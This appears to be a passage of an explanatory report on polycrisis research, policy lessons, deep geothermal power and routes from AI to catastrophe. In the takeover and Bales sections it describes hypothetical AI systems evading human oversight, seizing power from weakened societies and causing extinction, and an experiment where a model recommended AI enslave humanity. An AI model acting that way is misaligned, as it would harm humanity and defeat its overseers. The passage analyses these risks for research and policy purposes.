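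This makes experts state their assumptions about every pair of systems, which an author can avoid doing in a prose scenario. But the scores are still judgements, and a consistent scenario is not necessarily a probable one. The method also finds stable patterns, not the sequence of triggers that might lead to them, so it could not easily be used to test a story like the one about the drought.

### Three lessons for policy

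The framework's authors draw three lessons for governments. They do not apply them to AI, but Collins's material shows what applying them might involve.

Governments should first deal with interacting crises together, because a remedy for one can worsen another. Cooling a data centre with air saves water but generally uses more electricity. If a water agency forced data centres to switch to air cooling during a drought and heatwave, the grid could overload even if each agency did its job properly.

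The second lesson is to change the structure of systems as well as respond to events. Governments can add buffers, such as food reserves against harvest failures in several regions at once, and firebreaks, which limit how far a failure can spread. They can also keep communications working when the grid or satellites fail. The authors see a start in the stricter regulation of banks whose collapse would endanger the whole financial system. For AI, the same approach would mean reducing dependence on a few cloud providers. Canada plans a "sovereign cloud" partly for this reason, but Collins points out that the new cloud's data centres could be concentrated too. From May 2027, federally regulated Canadian institutions must follow new guidance on managing the risks of their AI models. That should help each institution, but it will not by itself stop them all from depending on the same providers.

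Buffers and firebreaks cost money. The authors ask governments to weigh resilience alongside efficiency, but to decide how much efficiency to give up, governments need some estimate of how likely and how damaging a cascade would be. The missing measurements therefore hinder policy decisions as well as research.

The last lesson is to look for high-leverage interventions, meaning small actions with large effects. These are possible because complex systems can change suddenly and reinforce their own changes. But the same features make it hard to predict which policy will matter and when, as the authors write elsewhere in the article. Citing Janzwood's work, among others, they add that some of this uncertainty can never be removed. A government might find a point of leverage and still move the system in the wrong direction.

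### Deep geothermal energy

The Cascade Institute's own candidate for a high-leverage intervention is geothermal power. It calls systems that draw heat from more than five kilometres underground "ultradeep". If drilling that deep became affordable, many places far from volcanoes and hot springs could produce steady electricity without burning fuel. The institute's researchers present this as a response to climate change and, since the recent war in Iran, as protection against oil shocks. One technology would thus ease pressures on two systems, as the third lesson recommends.

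Much of the programme's work is identifying obstacles to ultradeep geothermal power. The institute has published a plan for bringing the technology to commercial operation in Canada, guidance for provincial regulators, and studies of the gaps in drilling and prospecting technology. It also works on smaller projects, such as a handbook with the Fort Nelson First Nation in British Columbia. Its model for funding the research is the Alberta Oil Sands Technology and Research Authority, a public body that helped make oil sands profitable. The authority is an encouraging precedent for scaling up a difficult technology, but it also shows that public money can scale up a cause of the polycrisis.

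Janzwood wrote *Deep Geothermal Superpower* with Ian Graham, Ellen Quigley and Homer-Dixon. The paper argues that Canada can and should lead the world in ultradeep geothermal electricity. According to the University of Victoria, he is also research manager for "Scale-up and Acceleration" at Accelerating Community Energy Transformation, where "acceleration" refers to useful innovation. The Cascade Institute says this strand aims to find high-leverage points that connect local innovation to wider change, so his role puts the third policy lesson into practice.

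It is still uncertain whether ultradeep geothermal offers high leverage. The programme's plan aims to reach commercial operation, and the large effect is a forecast until drillers can reach such depths at a competitive price. The action may not be small, since Homer-Dixon, Graham and Quigley have compared the research effort they want to a "moonshot".

### AI as a tool of response

A search found no proposal by the institute to use AI to analyse or respond to crises. The closest thing it has published is *Max* (Parson 2020), a thought experiment about whether an AI could run an economy better than markets do. Central planning failed in the twentieth century largely because human planners could not gather and process enough information, and Parson considers whether advances in AI have changed that. The paper is about economic planning in general, not crisis response.

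Lawrence and colleagues list two services that use AI to monitor and predict the spread of disease, Epiwatch and BlueDot, but only as sources of data on one of their fourteen stresses. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, a partner in the institute's polycrisis programme, suggests that AI could help fill some gaps in data on shocks, but warns that AI has its own limitations.

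## Polycrisis, global catastrophe and human extinction

At its worst, a polycrisis could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. In the 2024 review article, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon, Janzwood and their co-authors take two thresholds for such harm from research on extreme risks. A catastrophic risk is an event that kills 10 to 25 percent of humanity (today, roughly 800 million to 2 billion people) or brings down civilization. An existential risk is one that wipes out humanity.

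A polycrisis need not amount to a global catastrophe or human extinction. Entangled crises qualify if they significantly worsen humanity's prospects, for example through a long, widespread decline in the quality of life. The authors admit that this lower threshold is somewhat ambiguous and leave it for later work to refine. A polycrisis also always involves several crises, whereas a single event, such as an asteroid strike, can be a global catastrophe.

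The second point means that an AI system that escaped control next year and killed everyone would cause an existential catastrophe but not, by the institute's definition, a polycrisis. It would be a polycrisis, and possibly a catastrophic one, if AI gradually weakened governments, markets and the news media until they failed together. The institute built its framework for gradual cases like this.

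### Janzwood on uncertainty

Janzwood's own work on catastrophic risk is about uncertainty. His 2021 dissertation, *Supporting uncertain policy decisions for global catastrophic risks*, consists of three articles. In one he studies how NASA's planetary defence programme, which deals with asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth, decides which research to fund. He finds that organizational and political factors affect every stage, from defining the problem to selecting projects. In another he examines the fixed vocabulary that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to express uncertainty. He analyses the wording of three special reports, interviews lead authors from two, and recommends ways to clear up what confused those authors.

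The remaining article is about the concept of uncertainty. Janzwood describes uncertainty as a lack of confidence, whereas scholars usually describe it as a lack of knowledge. He takes a Bayesian view, in which probabilities express how strongly someone believes something. He also wants scholars to grade uncertainty by how far it can be reduced. The 2024 review article, citing him, distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible in practice from uncertainty that is irreducible in principle. Janzwood treats human systems as a special case because they are reflexive, meaning that people react to predictions about them.

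Janzwood has not applied this scheme to AI, but it fits the question of when AI will surpass the best human experts. Part of the uncertainty is reducible, since researchers can give current models harder tasks and measure how quickly they improve. Another part is irreducible in practice, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. There may also be a part that no research could remove. For example, a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 could turn out wrong because it frightened governments into restricting AI development.

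Janzwood's time as a visiting researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap*, which he wrote with eight others, both link him to the field that studies human extinction. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a partner in the Cascade Institute's polycrisis programme and lists the Roadmap among its resources. The centre's researchers criticise their field for usually studying AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately and for making few connections to systemic risk. Scholars of systemic risk, in turn, rarely consider the worst outcomes.

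Constantin Arnscheidt, who co-wrote the Roadmap, has since worked with others on what they call systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk. In their account, early researchers treated risks as almost identical to hazards, such as an asteroid, and neglected how the world would cope with them. Yet nearly every catastrophe would do its damage through one worldwide system of trade, politics and supply. For example, a volcanic eruption that ruined harvests would kill far more people if grain exporters banned exports. By the same logic, an AI-designed virus would do more harm if hospitals were already full.

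### Two routes from AI to catastrophe

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a sudden event in which a superintelligent system acts and humanity either dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive kind and traces it to writers such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

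Kasirzadeh argues that this picture leaves out a slower route, which she calls accumulative. In it, smaller harms from AI, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold. None of them looks like a threat to human survival when it first appears. This resembles how stresses prepare the way for a crisis in the stress-trigger-crisis model.

Angela Kellett makes a similar argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). After 18 months of roundtables on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyberattacks and military AI, she concludes that AI adds a new category of risk and also changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks.

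### From many harms to one catastrophe

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) works out the slower route in the most detail. His polycrisis is narrower than the Cascade Institute's because all the harms in it come from AI. He aims to show that it is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it will happen or even that it is the most likely future.

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, if only with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds an AI agent with boundless aims, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. These assumptions rule out the standard takeover story, at least at the start. In this scenario, AI still becomes far more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research.

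Bales's first premise, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. People could misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. AI systems could fail by accident in hospitals or power grids, and automation could lower wages and concentrate wealth even if nobody intended harm. The premise requires only that enough of these harms occur. He concedes that some were still small when he wrote in early 2025. Disinformation campaigns, for instance, had probably had little effect on election results.

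INTERACTION, the next premise, is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of the same harms in isolation. Bales argues for this with a general mechanism rather than pair by pair. Any harm that reduces society's capacity to respond makes all the others harder to deal with. Rising inequality can produce unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy private health care and live in gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

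The last premise, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three ways this might happen:

- A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and use AI to keep it.
- Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another to AI, because those that refused would lose to competitors. The systems might then pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human welfare, and people might no longer be able to take back control.
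- AI systems could seize power from a society too damaged to stop them.

In the first two cases, most people could still be alive. Both cases count as existential catastrophes under Ord's definition, but not under the 2024 review article's definition, which requires extinction. So a reader can accept Bales's whole argument and still doubt that a polycrisis would cause human extinction.

INTERACTION is the best supported of the premises, since Bales can point to historical work on inequality and to the pandemic. CATASTROPHE is the weakest, and he calls it speculative. A society too weak to respond also seems incompatible with a dictatorship that has unprecedented control. Bales answers that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become strong. That is possible, but it makes the scenario more specific and therefore less likely.

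He also leaves out most of what might go right. AI could help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Leaving these possibilities out is reasonable in a study of how things might go badly wrong, but it means nobody can use the argument to estimate how likely the outcome is.

### The takeover objection

People who fear an AI takeover can object that a misaligned superintelligence might not need a financial crash, a famine or a failing state to cause human extinction. Such a system would be far more capable than people and have aims that conflict with theirs. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls loss of control over such a system the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. The system might treat human oversight as an obstacle to get around.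 It could then remake the Earth's environment for its own purposes and kill everyone through indifference.

Ó hÉigeartaigh generally thinks humanity would be hard to wipe out. *What could go wrong?*, a literature review of lists of catastrophes, summarizes his argument that most disasters leave survivors somewhere. For example, people could probably still live in Australia after a supervolcano cooled the planet. A superintelligence that regarded people as a threat, however, could search for the survivors.

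If this danger is real, listing AI as one of fourteen stresses may badly understate it. Lawrence and colleagues place AI alongside demographic divergence and economic headwinds, and they count how many systems each stress affects, which measures breadth rather than severity. An ageing population can do great damage, but it will not kill everyone. Lawrence and colleagues could fairly answer that they were listing slow pressures rather than ranking worst cases, and that a sudden takeover would be a trigger or a crisis in their model. That defence is less help to a government that uses the list to set priorities, because AI's score does not include the worst thing it might do.

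A better reply is that weak institutions make every route to catastrophe easier, including AI takeover. Bales gives two reasons. If people have already handed much of their power to AI systems, a system needs less ability to seize the rest and runs less risk in trying. A divided, exhausted and badly informed society is also less likely to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. A polycrisis might therefore allow a takeover to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

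Bales acknowledges that this is not an independent argument for takeover. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or that developers will keep it under control, has no reason to change their mind. The reply also does not settle whether good institutions would be enough. They could stop a company from building a dangerous system, or catch a system that was only somewhat more capable than people. But they might make no difference against a system that could outplan every government. So the reply gives little guidance on how to divide money between repairing institutions and AI safety research.

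The account also assumes that each crisis makes the others worse. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. That would worsen almost every other problem, but it would probably delay superintelligence by years.

### Collins on superintelligence

Christopher Collins comes closest among the institute's researchers to discussing AI takeover, in two pages of his June 2026 study for Canadian financial institutions. He writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI with intelligence and self-awareness equal to a human's, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one whose capabilities exceed those of humans. He notes that prominent scientists warn of human extinction and that the Center for AI Safety has compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. He calls both AGI and ASI "low-probability scenarios" that still deserve attention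 because the harm could be severe.

Self-awareness does not belong in the definition of AGI. The argument that AI could take over depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, and Ó hÉigeartaigh defines the dangerous kind of AGI by its autonomy and its superhuman ability to reason and plan. Collins himself describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on one narrow task and it began to misbehave in unrelated areas, giving violent advice and recommending that AI enslave humanity. This is alarming whether or not the model was self-aware. Requiring self-awareness also makes AGI look less likely than a definition based on ability alone would.

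The word "low-probability" is a separate problem. Collins gives no numerical probability or time period, and just before using the word he calls the timeline "deeply uncertain", citing researchers who expect AGI within a few years and others who strongly doubt it. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on how likely something is, which is no reason to call it unlikely. In Janzwood's terms, Collins reports a lack of confidence and then writes as though he had a confident estimate.

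Forecasts from later in 2026 make the phrase "low-probability" harder to defend. Dwarkesh Patel gave 2030 as his date for expert-level AI. Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, still gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, which was then a little over two years away. That is not a low probability. However, these are two people's judgements, and such an AI is more likely to arrive than to cause a catastrophe.

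Leaders of AI companies have also asked for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they bind. That suspicion is reasonable, and a call to slow down is not a probability estimate. Still, it is awkward for a risk study to treat AI as remote when its makers are asking governments to slow them down.

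Collins calls the arrival of AGI and ASI unlikely. In October 2026, a study in *The Lancet* identified malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats that could end humanity this century, but rated the likelihood of both as low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The arrival of AGI and ASI is a much less extreme event than people using AI to cause an extinction-level disaster, and ought to be more probable.

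His readers also have a narrower interest in the subject, because banks and insurers cannot hedge against extinction. He tells them that a widely publicized loss of control over an AI system, or a terrorist attack carried out with AI, could cause investors to reassess the whole industry very quickly. This advice is useful for disasters that are serious but survivable.

### A ranking of neglected risks

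In November 2026 the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risk (a structured search for emerging or neglected issues), led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge. According to the co-author Cremades (2026), its definition of a catastrophe covers anything that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems that everyone depends on, such as food, energy or government. This is near the upper end of the range of definitions in the 2024 review article.

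The group did the scan in 2024. One of the 32 scientists who took part describes the method in *What could go wrong?*. Each scientist proposed global issues that seemed to be escaping notice. The group then cut the 96 candidates to the 15 that most members considered most important.

| Rank | Issue |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems |
| 2 | Weak state capacity |
| 3 | Cascading failures of the global food system |
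| 4 | Displacement by climate change during a worsening polycrisis |
| 5 | Uncertain future of the ocean as a carbon sink |
| 6 | Declining collective ability to work out what is true |
| 7 | More powerful surveillance states |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races |
| 9 | Collapse of truth in the age of AI |
| 10 | Collisions of objects in orbit |
| 11 | Collapse of trade networks after the loss of key hubs |
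| 12 | Political radicalization driven by ecological damage |
| 13 | Large-scale heat stress |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without adequate oversight |
| 15 | Sudden warming if solar geoengineering starts and then stops |

Cremades counts five of the 15 as centred on AI and six on climate change. The top entry, AI in nuclear command systems, doesn't fit neatly into either of Kasirzadeh's routes. AI could shorten the time for decisions, reduce human oversight and open the systems to cyberattack. The catastrophe would be sudden, but it would be a nuclear war without any superintelligence involved.

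The list gives some support to the argument about weak institutions. Weak state capacity ranks second and the declining ability to establish the truth ranks sixth, and both are among the mechanisms in Bales's INTERACTION premise. Cremades writes that nearly all 15 issues involve institutions and that weak institutions make every other risk worse. However, the ranking is based on the judgement of a few dozen experts, and it does not measure how much worse weak institutions make the other risks.

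Loss of control over a superintelligence does not appear on the list. Its absence is weak evidence of how seriously the participants take it, because the organizers asked for overlooked issues and AI takeover is among the best-known dangers in the field. In other lists, AI's place depends on what the compilers were trying to include. A review of 31 books and seven reports, also described in *What could go wrong?*, found AI among the eight catastrophic risks that writers mention most often. A 2023 report for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office left AI out of its ten hazards most likely to escalate into global catastrophe and classed it, along with climate change, as a driver that cuts across them.
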